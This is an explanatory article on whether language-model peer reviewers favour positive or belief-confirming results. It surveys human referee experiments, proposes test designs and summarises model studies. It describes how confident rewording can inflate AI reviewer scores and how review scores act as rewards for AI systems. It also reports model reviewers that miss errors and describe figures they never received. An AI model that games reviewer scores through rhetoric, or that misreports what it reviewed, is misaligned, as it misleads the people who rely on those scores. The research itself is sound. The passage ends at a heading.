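# Do language-model reviewers prefer positive and belief-confirming results?

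## What the preferences are, and how language models review papers

In peer review, journals, conferences and funding bodies ask specialists to judge research before accepting it. These referees, or reviewers, read the manuscript, write comments and usually give numerical scores, which an editor or committee uses to make a decision. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can now do roughly the same job, taking in a whole manuscript and returning a report with scores. Some referees have these models write their reviews, and some developers use them to grade papers written by other AI systems.

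Experiments on human referees since the 1970s suggest that a study's outcome affects its score even when nothing else about the study differs. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including reviews, so they may have picked up the same tendency. It is hard to establish whether they have, because "positivity bias" can refer to several different preferences, and a reviewer can have any one of them without the others.

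### One study, two results

In a hypothetical trial of a reading programme, researchers randomly assign 400 pupils, half to weekly tutoring and half to ordinary lessons, and compare their test scores at the end of the year. In version A of the paper, the tutored pupils score 0.25 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant. In version B, the difference is 0.02 and the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.22, so the paper reports no significant effect. Both versions have the same question, pupils, test, analysis and interval width.

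Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, argued that if a study's question is relevant and its method adequate, the result should interest scientists whatever it is. He thought referees should give the introduction and methods much more weight than the findings and their interpretation. He also argued from the logic of falsification that contrary results carry more information, because a failed prediction counts conclusively against a theory while a successful one proves nothing.

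That last step is hard to accept for version B. A null result is seldom a clean refutation, since the tutors may not have turned up or the test may not have been sensitive enough. Reviewers also judge importance, and a programme that works is arguably more useful to a school than one that does not. A reviewer could therefore defend rating A somewhat higher for its contribution. Rating A's methods higher is much harder to defend, because the two methods sections are identical. An implausibly large effect would be a reason to recheck the methods, but 0.25 is not implausible. A reviewer also has no good excuse for catching a flaw in B and missing the same flaw in A. The best evidence of bias from this kind of experiment is therefore how reviewers rate the methods and whether they catch errors that both versions share.

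A *positive result* here means a finding that is statistically significant, or that shows that the proposed method works or the hypothesis holds. A *null result* shows no significant effect or no improvement. A reviewer has a *positive-result preference* if they score one version of a paper above another because its result is positive.

*Confirmation preference* means scoring a study higher because its result agrees with what somebody already believes. That person may be the reviewer, the prompter (the person who types the request to a language model) or an author of the study. A reviewer who thinks tutoring is a waste of money, and scores according to that belief, will rate version B higher, which is the opposite of a positive-result preference. A prompter who mentions a long-standing suspicion that such programmes do nothing may also get a warmer report on B. If the authors' introduction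 predicts that one session a week is too little to help, B confirms their prediction, and a reviewer who rewards correct predictions will favour it. Authors more often predict an effect and report finding one, so the result is positive and also confirms their hypothesis. Researchers can then tell which of the two affected the score only by using a design that separates them.

*Framing* is how a paper words and emphasises its result. The abstract of version B could state that tutoring failed to improve reading, or that the trial rules out gains above 0.22 standard deviations with 95% confidence. Both sentences describe the same interval. A reviewer that scores them differently is responding to the wording, and the outcome itself may or may not affect its score.

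*Score inflation* is general leniency, meaning that a model scores papers higher on average than human reviewers do, whatever the papers found. Suppose human referees give both versions 5 out of 10. A model that gives both a 7 inflates its scores but has no preference. A model that gives A a 6 and B a 4 has a clear preference, yet its average on an even mix of the two matches the human average. If nine out of ten papers report positive results, the second model's average rises to 5.8, and it looks lenient. Comparing averages therefore can't distinguish inflation from a preference. The distinction matters when a developer uses the score as a reward, the number that decides which of an AI system's papers to keep or how to train the system. Adding two points only to papers with positive results changes which papers win, whereas the ranking stays the same if every paper gets them.

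### How a model reviewer produces a score

A model reviewer is a language model that receives a paper and a review form and returns comments and scores. According to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), earlier systems predicted acceptance from a paper's abstract and metadata or estimated its review score, and models began to read full manuscripts and write complete, credible reviews only around 2023.

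In the simplest setup, the whole review takes place in one long text. The operator converts the paper to plain text, often losing the figures, and attaches the review form. A typical conference form has fields for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, followed by scores for soundness, presentation and contribution and an overall recommendation. Each point on the scale has a verbal label. The operator also adds a prompt, which tells the model what role to take, how strict to be and how to lay out the answer.

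The model then writes its review one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. The score is also drawn this way, and no separate step measures the paper. A "6" for the overall rating is a likely continuation of the manuscript, the form, the prompt and any comments the model has already written. A remark in the prompt or a boastful sentence in the abstract can therefore shift the score in the same way that a sound experiment can.

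Because the drawing is partly random, the same paper may get a 6 on one run and a 5 on the next. Operators can run the model several times and average the results. Write the score on run *r* as

s_r = q + b + e_r,

where *q* is the score the paper merits, *b* is a constant lean in the reviewer (towards positive results, say) and *e_r* is chance variation with mean zero and variance σ². If the runs are independent, the average of *k* runs has expected value q + b and variance σ²/k. Five runs cut the variance to a fifth and leave the lean exactly where it was. A panel of human referees at least has the chance that one member's beliefs offset another's, whereas repeated runs of a single model with a single prompt share the same *b*.

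More elaborate systems depart from this pattern in ways that could affect what a model inherits. According to Wu and colleagues, plain prompting tends to yield generic and overly positive comments. Developers have responded by fine-tuning models, that is, training them further on actual reviews. OpenReviewer, for instance, is a small Llama model (an openly available model from Meta) fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Other systems split the work among several copies of a model. In MARG, separate agents criticise a paper's experiments, clarity and impact, directed by a leader agent. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward shapes the model's behaviour. Remor's reward combines measures of how critical, relevant and actionable its reviews are.

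Fine-tuning on human reviews may well make a model's reviews less bland, but it also directly trains the model to copy whatever influenced the human scores. If referees gave papers lower scores for null results, a model that predicts those scores accurately will do the same.

### How far model reviewing has spread

The most widely repeated figure comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, used a detector to sort reviews for the 2026 conference into five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. The detector classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells AI-text detection, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

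Emi also ran the detector on reviews from 2022 as a control. It wrongly labelled about one in 1,000 of them as lightly AI-edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that the tool rarely flags reviews written without AI. It is much weaker evidence of how the tool handles a referee who read the paper, settled on a score and had a model turn rough notes into prose, because the 2022 reviews could hardly contain such cases. Only reviews in which the model formed the judgement count as model reviewing here, and no detector can determine who chose the score. The 21% is best read as a rough indication of that practice at one conference, whose referees are AI researchers and probably more willing than most to use the tools.

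ICLR responded by restating its policy that reviewers who use a language model must disclose this and remain responsible for the model's output. According to Emi's summary of the conference's guidelines, reviewers may use a model to help with spelling and grammar, but a review written entirely by a model may breach the code of ethics.

Model-written text had appeared in reviews well before that. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release and estimated that a model could have written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text. This is a share of all review text, while Pangram's figure is a share of individual reviews, so comparing the two does not give a growth rate.

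### What human referees do

If models inherit a preference from human reviewing, the natural baseline is how strong that preference is in humans and what form it takes. Few experiments have measured this, and the most famous one did not test for a dislike of null results.

Mahoney recruited 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a journal committed to behaviourist psychology, and sent each a short manuscript about a fictitious experiment with preschool children. The experiment tested whether rewarding a child for an activity undermines the child's interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists mostly denied that it did. All the reviewers saw the same introduction and methods. One group read results that favoured reward, and another read the same tables and graph with two labels swapped, so that the data counted against it. A third group saw no results. Two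 more groups saw ambiguous results, one with a discussion that argued for reward and the other with a discussion that argued against it.

Sixty-seven reviews came back. On a scale from 0 to 6, referees rated the methods at 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they did not, although the methods were identical. Ratings for scientific contribution were 4.3 and 2.4, and overall recommendations were 3.2 and 1.8. Referees who saw no results gave a mean recommendation of 3.4, about the same as those who saw results supporting behaviourism. Ambiguous results received the lowest recommendations (0.5 and 1.4), and the slant of the discussion made no detectable difference.

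A typing error in the manuscript provided one more measure. The text described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table showed twelve children. The problem was pointed out by 25% of the referees who received congenial results and 71.4% of those who received uncongenial ones, which works out to three of 12 and ten of 14.

These large differences come from very few referees. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of experiments on peer review, points out that with groups this small, the gap could arise if one group happened to include more harsh referees. This worry is more serious because referees who read the same version agreed little. Their agreement on the overall recommendation was only 0.30, whereas they had predicted 0.72. Mahoney also inferred his referees' beliefs from their tie to the journal rather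 than measuring them. Boudreau seems right to regard the study as a conceptual precursor that shows such a bias is possible but does not establish its size.

Boudreau's account misdescribes the study in three ways. In Mahoney's text, the higher scores went to results that supported behaviour modification, not to results that confirmed the stated hypothesis that rewards undermine interest. The contradiction was an oversight, not deliberate, and the original figure is 25%, not 31%. Mahoney's "negative" result was a finding in the unwelcome direction, not a null. The experiment is therefore evidence of confirmation preference, for the belief the reviewers were presumed to hold, and does not test positive-result preference.

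A larger trial, at two orthopaedic journals in 2008 and 2009, did use a null result. Seth Leopold and colleagues wrote two versions of a paper about an invented trial of two antibiotic regimens, one in which one regimen prevented infection better and one in which there was no difference between them. Both versions had identical methods sections and, as Science News' *Journal bias* reported, five planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers to the two versions, and 210 returned reports. Of those who reviewed the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who reviewed the null version. Reviewers of the positive version also rated the methods higher (8.24 against 7.53) and found fewer of the planted errors (0.41 on average against 0.85).

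The effect varied by journal. Science News' *Reviewers prefer positive findings* reports figures that Leopold presented at a conference: 98% against 71% at one journal, and a similar but statistically insignificant tendency at the other. The trial also used only one manuscript in one speciality. Nobody measured what the reviewers expected of the two regimens, so some of the gap could still reflect agreement with prior belief. Even so, this is the cleanest human evidence of a positive-result preference, because the difference appears in the methods ratings and error counts, which a paper's results should affect least.

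Elson, Huff and Utz (2020) found a smaller effect in *Metascience on Peer Review*. They added a dummy abstract to the real submissions to a psychology conference they were organising, and gave each of 127 reviewers a version with either a significant or a non-significant main result. The significant version scored roughly one point higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.039), a difference the organisers thought unlikely to have changed acceptance rates much. In *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, Neuroskeptic, a science blogger who was the conference's keynote speaker, notes two limits of the study. An abstract of at most 300 words gives reviewers little besides the result to judge, which could exaggerate the effect. The study could also understate it, because the conference's parent association was unusually sympathetic to open-science reforms and its members may have taken extra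 care to be fair to null results.

Economists show the pattern too. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) gave researchers short descriptions of four studies and randomly varied whether the main estimate was large and significant or close to zero, while holding the standard error constant. About 500 economists took part, according to the researchers' summary in VoxEU's *null result penalty*. They judged the null versions less publishable, less important and lower in quality. They also judged them less precisely estimated, which was a mistake because the standard errors were the same. According to the abstract reproduced in NHH's *The Null Result Penalty* (2023), journal editors showed a penalty about as large as doctoral students did, and the penalty grew when experts had predicted a large effect. This last finding weakens the defence of the penalty as a judgement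 about information, because readers ought to learn more from a null result that contradicts the experts than from one that was expected. The design is limited because participants rated brief descriptions with nothing at stake, and a low rating for publishability may be a forecast of how other referees would behave.

A far larger survey points the same way, though it gave respondents even less to read. *Significance as a publication booster* (2022), a poster on this survey of 15,778 scientists in German-speaking countries, reports that an insignificant result in a hypothetical abstract lowered both its expected chance of publication and the rating of its methods.

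Few of these designs separate a preference for significant results from a preference for confirmed hypotheses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?* describes one that does, an online experiment from clinical psychology. Researchers thought abstracts with non-significant results were less likely to be submitted, read or cited, but showed no such bias against abstracts whose results were inconsistent with the hypothesis. This finding may apply only to this group, and the ratings concerned what would probably happen to an abstract rather than its merit.

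Records of real submissions give weaker evidence of a preference for positive results than the experiments do. In *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) found that referees' recommendations became more favourable as statistical significance rose, but the review process as a whole barely changed the distribution of test statistics. One reason may be that editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers before sending them to referees. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed reports of controlled trials submitted to the medical journal *JAMA*. After adjusting for study quality and other characteristics, it put the odds of publication for positive studies at 1.30 times those for negative ones (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96), which is compatible with either no preference or a substantial one. Neither study isolates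 how a paper's results affect referees, because real submissions differ in many other ways and editors can overrule referees.

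## Experiments that change a study's result and keep its method

The most direct way to find out whether a model reviewer prefers positive results is to do what Leopold's team did with orthopaedic referees: write two versions of a study that differ only in the result, and compare the scores. This is an *outcome-swap test*. With *n* studies, the quantity to estimate is

D = (1/n) Σ [s(m_i, positive) − s(m_i, null)],

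where m_i is the question and method of study *i*, and *s* is the score it receives with a positive or a null result, averaged over several runs. The reading trial would contribute one term to this sum, equal to 2 for a model that gave version A a 6 and version B a 4.

Taking the difference removes the effect of a reviewer's general leniency, unless the reviewer is so lenient that both versions score near the top of the scale, which hides any preference. Researchers can also compute D separately for each field on the review form, such as soundness or contribution.

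A positive D would show that a model has a preference, but not where the preference came from. To support a claim that models inherited it from human reviewing, researchers would also need to measure D for human reviewers, using the same studies and the same review form. If the model's D is 0.5 and the human D is zero, the preference probably came from somewhere else, such as the prompt. Existing human trials can't provide this comparison because their manuscripts and rating scales differ from those given to models. Even an exact match would be consistent with inheritance without proving it, since humans and models could develop the same preference for different reasons.

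### The coffee abstracts

*ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) comes closest to an outcome-swap test on a language model. Liu and Shah wrote ten pairs of short abstracts, with one abstract in each pair meant to be plainly better. They told GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that it was an expert conference reviewer and could accept only one of the two. They collected three responses to each pair and counted the pair as a failure if any response was wrong. GPT-4 failed six of the ten pairs.

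One of the failures was a pair of abstracts that Liu and Shah labelled "positive result bias". Both describe a randomised study of whether drinking coffee changes how fast people walk. One study has 342 participants and p = 0.05001, so it fails to reject the null hypothesis. The other has 212 participants and p = 0.04999, so it reports a statistically significant effect. The rest of the method is the same. All three responses chose the study with the significant result.

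The two studies provide nearly the same evidence against the null hypothesis. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, a p-value of 0.05 means that the estimate is about two standard errors from zero. That is a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations in the larger study, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.42, and about 0.27 in the smaller one, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.54. These figures are approximate because Liu and Shah's imaginary researchers used a rank test. GPT-4 rejected the larger study, which had measured the effect more precisely.

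This comparison tests whether GPT-4 gave weight to the 0.05 threshold itself. It is not a clean outcome swap, because the sample sizes differ and the results are nearly the same. The similar results make it a sharper test in one respect, since nobody could defend choosing the significant study by arguing that it was much more informative.

The prompt is a better defence of GPT-4's answer. Liu and Shah told GPT-4 to accept the paper with "the stronger results", defined as the one making the greater scientific contribution, and to apply no other criterion. Many researchers would take "stronger results" to mean significant ones. In the response that Liu and Shah print, GPT-4 said that the p-values were very close and that the larger study might have more statistical power, but that this made no difference under the acceptance criteria. GPT-4 might have answered differently on a form with a separate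 score for soundness.

A forced choice also doesn't measure how strong the preference is. A model that would score the two abstracts 0.1 points apart picks the same winner as a model that would score them three points apart. The order of the abstracts may also have affected the choice, since the one with the significant result came second. *Surface or Substance?* (Al-Amodi, 2026) cites several studies in which language-model judges changed their preference between two texts depending on which came first.

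The three responses all concern one pair of abstracts, so they amount to a single observation of how GPT-4 treated results. A model choosing at random would have a one-in-eight chance of picking the significant study all three times. GPT-4 also got all three responses wrong on each of two other pairs that did not involve null results, one about the range of parameters an algorithm covers and one about a mathematical lower bound, so it may simply have been poor at comparing abstracts.

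GPT-4 did better on another coffee pair, in which both studies had 1,332 participants and found p = 0.35. One abstract reported no evidence of an effect and included a hope that others would run larger studies. The other claimed to have "definitely proved" that coffee has no effect. GPT-4 preferred the careful version in all three responses, and in the printed one it explained that failing to find evidence of an effect does not prove that there is none. This is some evidence that GPT-4 could recognise a well-reported null result, although only the careful abstract described its study as preregistered, which may have influenced the choice. Because both results were null, the pair doesn't test whether GPT-4 would have preferred a positive one.

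Two other texts in *ReviewerGPT?* come closer to an outcome swap than either coffee pair, although Liu and Shah wrote them to test error detection. They are among 13 short papers that each contain a deliberate mistake. In both, researchers train a classifier to tell the writing of master's students from that of PhD students. They plan to conclude that the styles differ if the classifier beats chance, and that they do not differ if it doesn't. The second inference is the mistake, because a classifier can fail for many other reasons. The classifier's accuracy is 80% in one paper and 50%, or chance level, in the other.

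Liu and Shah collected three responses to each of three prompts for each paper. GPT-4 spotted the mistake in all nine responses to the 50% paper but in only three of the nine to the 80% paper. Reviewers in Leopold's trial also found more planted errors when the result was null, but here there is a good reason for the difference. The 50% paper's whole conclusion depends on the faulty half of its rule, while the 80% paper never uses that half, so its conclusion stands. Liu and Shah suggest that the placement of the faulty inference at the end of the 50% paper also helped. An error count can reveal a preference only if the planted error damages both versions equally, as a miscounted sample would.

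The coffee pair shows that GPT-4 in 2023, when told to look for strong results, favoured a significant result over a near-identical insignificant one. It can't show how often GPT-4 did this or how much it would have changed a score, and we can't infer from it how the much more capable models released since would behave.

### Recent near misses

An incomplete search found no outcome-swap tests, in any field, on models from 2025 or 2026. One may exist, perhaps among studies of how models grade clinical trial abstracts. Several recent experiments use similar methods to answer other questions, and their findings help show what a proper test would need.

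*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compares reviews of original papers with reviews of copies that contain a fault in reasoning. The reviewers include Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, two systems built for the task, and general models from the DeepSeek and Phi families given a reviewing prompt. None showed a significant change in score, and the smallest p-value after correction for multiple testing was 0.42. These null results don't prove that the faults had no effect, but they raise the possibility that some reviewers hardly respond to a paper's content. In an outcome-swap test, such a reviewer would have a D close to zero and look fair. The test therefore needs a third version of each study, with an obvious, serious flaw, to check that the score can move.

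Error counts have a similar weakness, because comparing the two versions is uninformative if a model finds none of the planted errors in either. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of model reviewers, found that they missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given.

The best evidence on how current models treat negative findings concerns their beliefs, and involves no reviewing. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line. They then revealed the results of related experiments one by one. After each result, the model stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The change in belief from result *k* is

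w_k = logit(p_k) − logit(p_{k−1}),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p).

The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released this year. On average, every model raised its probability after a supporting result, lowered it after a refuting one and changed it little after an inconclusive one. Igoe and colleagues found that hypotheses turned out to be true more often than the models predicted, the opposite of what would happen if the models were inclined to believe whatever hypothesis they read. The models also changed their probabilities more in response to evidence than the eventual outcomes justified.

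This suggests that models can accept evidence against a hypothesis. It doesn't settle whether they prefer positive results when reviewing, because a reviewer can fully believe a null result and still give the paper a low score. The economists in Chopra and colleagues' experiment judged a study's worth, which the probability that a gene responds to a drug doesn't measure.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, a preprint from April 2026, argues that model reviewers may be worse at recognising flawed work because they learned from a literature of mostly positive results. It proposes comparing reviews that models write with and without examples of failed research in the prompt. That experiment would test whether such examples improve reviewing, but it would not measure D, because the result of the paper under review stays the same.

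### How much preference is justified

Suppose someone runs the test and finds a D of 0.5 on the overall score. Some of that could be reasonable if readers learn more from positive results. Statisticians disagree about whether this is true, mostly because they make different assumptions about what readers already believe.

In *The Certainty Bound*, Pollanen (2026) uses figures meant to resemble psychology before its recent reforms. One in ten tested hypotheses is true. The significance level is 0.05, so 5% of false hypotheses produce a significant result. Power, the chance that a study detects a true effect, is 0.35. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 are true, and studies detect 35 of them and miss 65. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 45 produce a significant result and 855 do not. So 35 of the 80 significant results (44%) are right, compared with 855 of the 920 null results (93%).

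Pollanen concludes that in such a field null results are more informative than significant ones, and that journals which filter for positive findings select the less reliable kind. The conclusion about reliability follows from the numbers, but the one about information doesn't. Null results are usually right here mainly because 90% of the hypotheses are false to begin with. A null result raises the chance that a hypothesis is false only from 90% to 93%, while a significant result raises the chance that it is true from 10% to 44%. In terms of odds, a significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect by 0.35/0.05 = 7, while a null result multiplies them by 0.65/0.95, or about 0.68.

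The balance depends on the starting belief and on power. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, all at a significance level of 0.05. The second row uses Pollanen's figures for a well-powered randomised trial, and the last two rows are further illustrations.

| Chance of a real effect beforehand | Power | Chance after a significant result | Chance after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
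| 10% | 0.35 | 44% | 7% |
| 30% | 0.80 | 87% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 94% | 17% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 99% | 65% |

In the bottom row, where nearly everyone expected an effect, a null result lowers the probability by 25 percentage points, while a significant result raises it by only nine. A reviewer who cared about information would therefore prefer the null result in that row and the significant result in the top row. Neither case supports giving positive results a fixed bonus across all papers.

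Abadie (2018), in *On Statistical Non-Significance*, makes the strongest argument for null results. He observes that in much of economics hardly anybody believes an effect is exactly zero. An anti-poverty programme, for example, surely has some effect, however small. A large enough study will therefore almost always reject the hypothesis of exactly zero, and readers learn little when it does. A null result from a large study is surprising, and it shows that the effect must be close to zero.

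Abadie also considers readers who give some probability *q* to an effect of exactly zero. In a very large study with significance level α, a significant result multiplies their belief in any given non-zero effect by

1 / (qα + 1 − q).

With α = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the factor is 1.9. With q = 0.9, Pollanen's starting point, it is 6.9. So under Abadie's formula, significant results are very informative in a field where most hypotheses are false. His case for null results is persuasive for large studies of effects that probably exist, but much weaker for small studies of unlikely effects.

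Both arguments depend on readers learning only whether a result was significant. A model reviewer with the whole manuscript also has the estimate and its interval, which weakens much of the case for preferring either result. In Abadie's example with normally distributed beliefs and data, a reader who starts with variance σ² and sees *n* observations ends up with variance σ²/(1 + nσ²), whatever the estimate is. Versions A and B of the reading trial therefore leave such a reader equally certain about what tutoring does.

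D for soundness should therefore be about zero in every field. D for contribution can reasonably be above zero when a positive result gives people something they can use, and below zero when a null result overturns a common belief. The overall recommendation combines soundness and contribution, so it is hard to call a modest D there a bias without looking at the other scores.

Machine learning makes this harder because better performance is often the contribution itself. Al-Amodi describes accuracy scores and benchmark comparisons as part of the core evidence for a computer science paper's contribution. If a new training method does no better than the old one, practitioners have nothing to adopt. They may not learn much from the failure either, since poor settings or a programming mistake could have caused it, and many possible modifications don't help. A reviewer who gives such a paper a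 low contribution score is probably applying the review form correctly.

Other machine-learning papers test whether a widely used technique makes any difference. A careful null result there could prevent a lot of wasted computing, so a reviewer has less reason to mark it down. An outcome-swap test in this field should include both these papers and papers that propose new methods, and report the two groups separately. If reviewers penalize null results as heavily for common techniques as for new methods, the usefulness of the result can't explain the penalty.

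### A test that separates outcome from wording

Authors usually write about positive results with more confidence than null ones. Changing "tutoring improves reading" to "we found no clear evidence that tutoring improves reading" changes the tone as well as the result. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that model reviewers substantially preferred confident rewrites of papers with the same scientific content, often by enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Researchers who simply swap the outcome could therefore mistake a response to confident wording for a preference for positive results.

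The solution is to write four versions of each study, crossing the two outcomes with two styles. For the reading trial, the confident null version could state that the data clearly rule out gains above 0.22 standard deviations, and the cautious positive version that tutoring may improve reading. Suppose a model gave these average scores:

| | Confident wording | Cautious wording |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 6.4 | 6.0 |
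| Null result | 5.9 | 5.5 |

A positive result raises the score by 0.5 points in either style, and confident wording raises it by 0.4 points with either result. An experimenter who compared only the confident positive version with the cautious null version would find a difference of 0.9 points and attribute all of it to the outcome. Comparing all four scores would also show whether the effect of the outcome depends on the style. If the cautious null version scored 4.9, the outcome would make a difference of 0.5 points in confident prose and 1.1 in cautious prose, and authors could avoid much of the penalty for a null result by writing more confidently.

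The studies should be unpublished or invented, because a model may remember the real result of a published one. The experimenters must change the result everywhere it appears, including tables and figures, while keeping the sample size and the width of the confidence interval. In about half the studies, the authors should predict no effect, so that a positive result doesn't always confirm their hypothesis. The model should review each version in a separate session, since a model that sees two versions side by side can easily guess the experiment's purpose, and it should use an ordinary conference review form.

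The number of studies needed depends on how much the outcome effect varies from one study to the next. For each study, take the average gap between its positive and null versions across the two styles, and let σ_d be the standard deviation of those gaps. To detect a true mean gap of δ with a 5% significance level and 80% power, the experimenters need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ_d² / δ²

studies. With δ = 0.2 points and σ_d = 0.8, this comes to 126. An experiment of that size would also make a null finding useful. If the measured gap were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.14 and rule out a preference of 0.2. At five runs per version, the whole test takes 2,520 model reviews, which is well within the means of a university group.

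The value of 0.8 is an assumption. In Al-Amodi's experiment, GPT-4o-mini rated conference abstracts from 1 to 100 before and after changes to their numerical wording. The reported averages and effect sizes imply that the paired differences had a standard deviation of 3.4 to 3.8 points, or somewhat under 0.4 on a ten-point scale. If the standard deviation were that small here, fewer than 30 studies would be enough. But swapping a result changes much more of a paper than editing the numbers in its abstract, and the effect probably varies more between studies, so 0.8 is safer. Extra runs can't substitute for extra studies, because they don't reduce the variation between studies. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 points takes about four times as many studies, or roughly 500, if the outcome gaps in the two styles vary independently.

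Testing human referees would be much harder than testing models. A referee who has read one version can't fairly judge the other, so each referee contributes one score, and the differences between harsh and lenient referees no longer cancel out. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a gap of 0.2 takes about 880 reviews for each outcome. Detecting a one-point gap, like the one Elson, Huff and Utz found, takes only 36. Researchers could therefore find out fairly easily whether a model has a small preference for positive results, but they would struggle to establish that human referees have one of the same size.

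## Experiments that change the wording and keep the result

Several research groups have varied only the wording, whereas the crossed design also varies the outcome. They ask a language model to rewrite a finished paper in a bolder or more cautious style, then give each version to a model reviewer in a separate session. If the methods, data and findings stay the same, the new version is a *content-preserving rewrite*, and a consistent gap in scores between the versions is a response to framing.

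These experiments show how much wording alone changes a model's reviews, and so how much of an apparent preference for positive results wording might explain. They can't show whether a model prefers positive results, because every version of a paper reports the same result.

### Six features of scientific writing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of average human rating, and removed the authors' names and affiliations. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then rewrote each paper several times, each time changing one of six features of the writing throughout. For each feature, each model wrote one version that amplified it and another that muted it, which gave 12 rewrites per paper from each model,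 or 2,880 in all.

Five model reviewers rated the originals and the rewrites without knowing which was which: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each reviewed every version twice, once with a standard conference prompt and once with a stricter one. For each rewrite, the quantity of interest is

Δ = s(rewrite) − s(original),

where both scores come from the same reviewer using the same prompt. The table shows the average change in the overall rating, on a ten-point scale, across both rewriters, all five reviewers and both prompts.

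| Feature | Amplified version | Muted version | Change when amplified | Change when muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Stresses the reported comparisons and patterns | Plays down the method's advantage over others | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Novelty stance | Asserts claims and novelty more firmly | States them more cautiously | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Scope | Frames the findings as broadly as the evidence allows | Ties them to the settings tested | +0.14 | −0.29 |
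| Contributions | Signposts them explicitly | Works them into the narrative | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical register | More formal | Plainer | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | Simpler | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The score gap between the amplified and muted versions measures the effect of framing better than comparing either one with the original, because a language model wrote both versions but not the original. This gap was 0.59 points for evidence framing, 0.54 for novelty stance and 0.43 for scope. It was 0.14 or less for the other features, and sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. The reviewers therefore responded to how strongly a paper presented its evidence and claims, not to impressive prose in general.

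Gaps of this size can affect decisions. Li and colleagues count a rating of 6 or higher as a weak accept. Versions with amplified evidence framing received such ratings 13 percentage points more often than versions with muted evidence framing. The difference was 12 points for novelty stance and 9 for scope. For each of these three features, the amplified version scored higher on average for more than 100 of the 120 papers.

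For evidence and novelty, soundness and contribution scores also differed more between versions than presentation scores did. Ideally, presentation scores would have differed more, because the writing had changed and the methods were supposed to be identical.

### Low scores rise and high scores fall

The reviewer's original score strongly predicted how a rewrite would change it. Under the standard prompt, amplified evidence framing raised scores by an average of 1.05 points for papers originally rated 3 or lower and lowered them by an average of 0.19 points for papers rated 8 or higher. This might suggest that weak papers benefit most from emphasis.

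Chance is a more likely explanation for much of the pattern. A single score includes random variation, so papers with very low scores are disproportionately ones that were scored too low by chance. These papers tend to score higher on a second review, whether or not the text has changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this regression to the mean may contribute to the pattern, and two of their other results suggest that its contribution is large.

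Muted rewrites also raised the scores of low-scoring papers. When GPT-5.5 was both rewriter and reviewer, papers it had originally rated 3 or lower rose by 0.67 points with amplified evidence framing and by 0.50 points with muted framing. Li and colleagues also tested rewrites that amplified all six features at once. The average change fell from +1.42 for papers with the lowest original model scores to −0.88 for those with the highest. When they sorted the same papers by human rating, which doesn't contain the model's random error, the change was between +0.10 and +0.28 in every band, with no clear trend.

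### Reviewers and rewriters differ

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. With Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini rated amplified evidence framing 1.03 points above muted framing. GPT-5.5 rated the same versions only 0.33 points apart.

Sonnet 5 generally scored rewritten papers below the originals. It scored papers 0.31 points lower when GPT-5.5 had amplified their evidence and 0.44 points lower when GPT-5.5 had muted it. Comparing the two shows that Sonnet 5 scored amplified versions higher than muted ones but marked both down for something about the rewriting itself. Testing only the amplified versions would have wrongly suggested that emphasizing evidence lowers its scores.

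The choice of rewriter also mattered. Under the standard prompt, the gap for evidence framing was 0.63 points when Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers and 0.30 when GPT-5.5 did. The effects of separate features were also not additive. Under the same prompt, Opus 4.8's six versions that each amplified one feature gained an average of 0.19 points, which would total more than a point if the effects were additive. Its version that amplified all six gained 0.29, and GPT-5.5's gained 0.02. The table therefore describes particular pairs of models and shouldn't be used to predict how a given change of wording will affect a given paper.

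### Did the findings stay the same?

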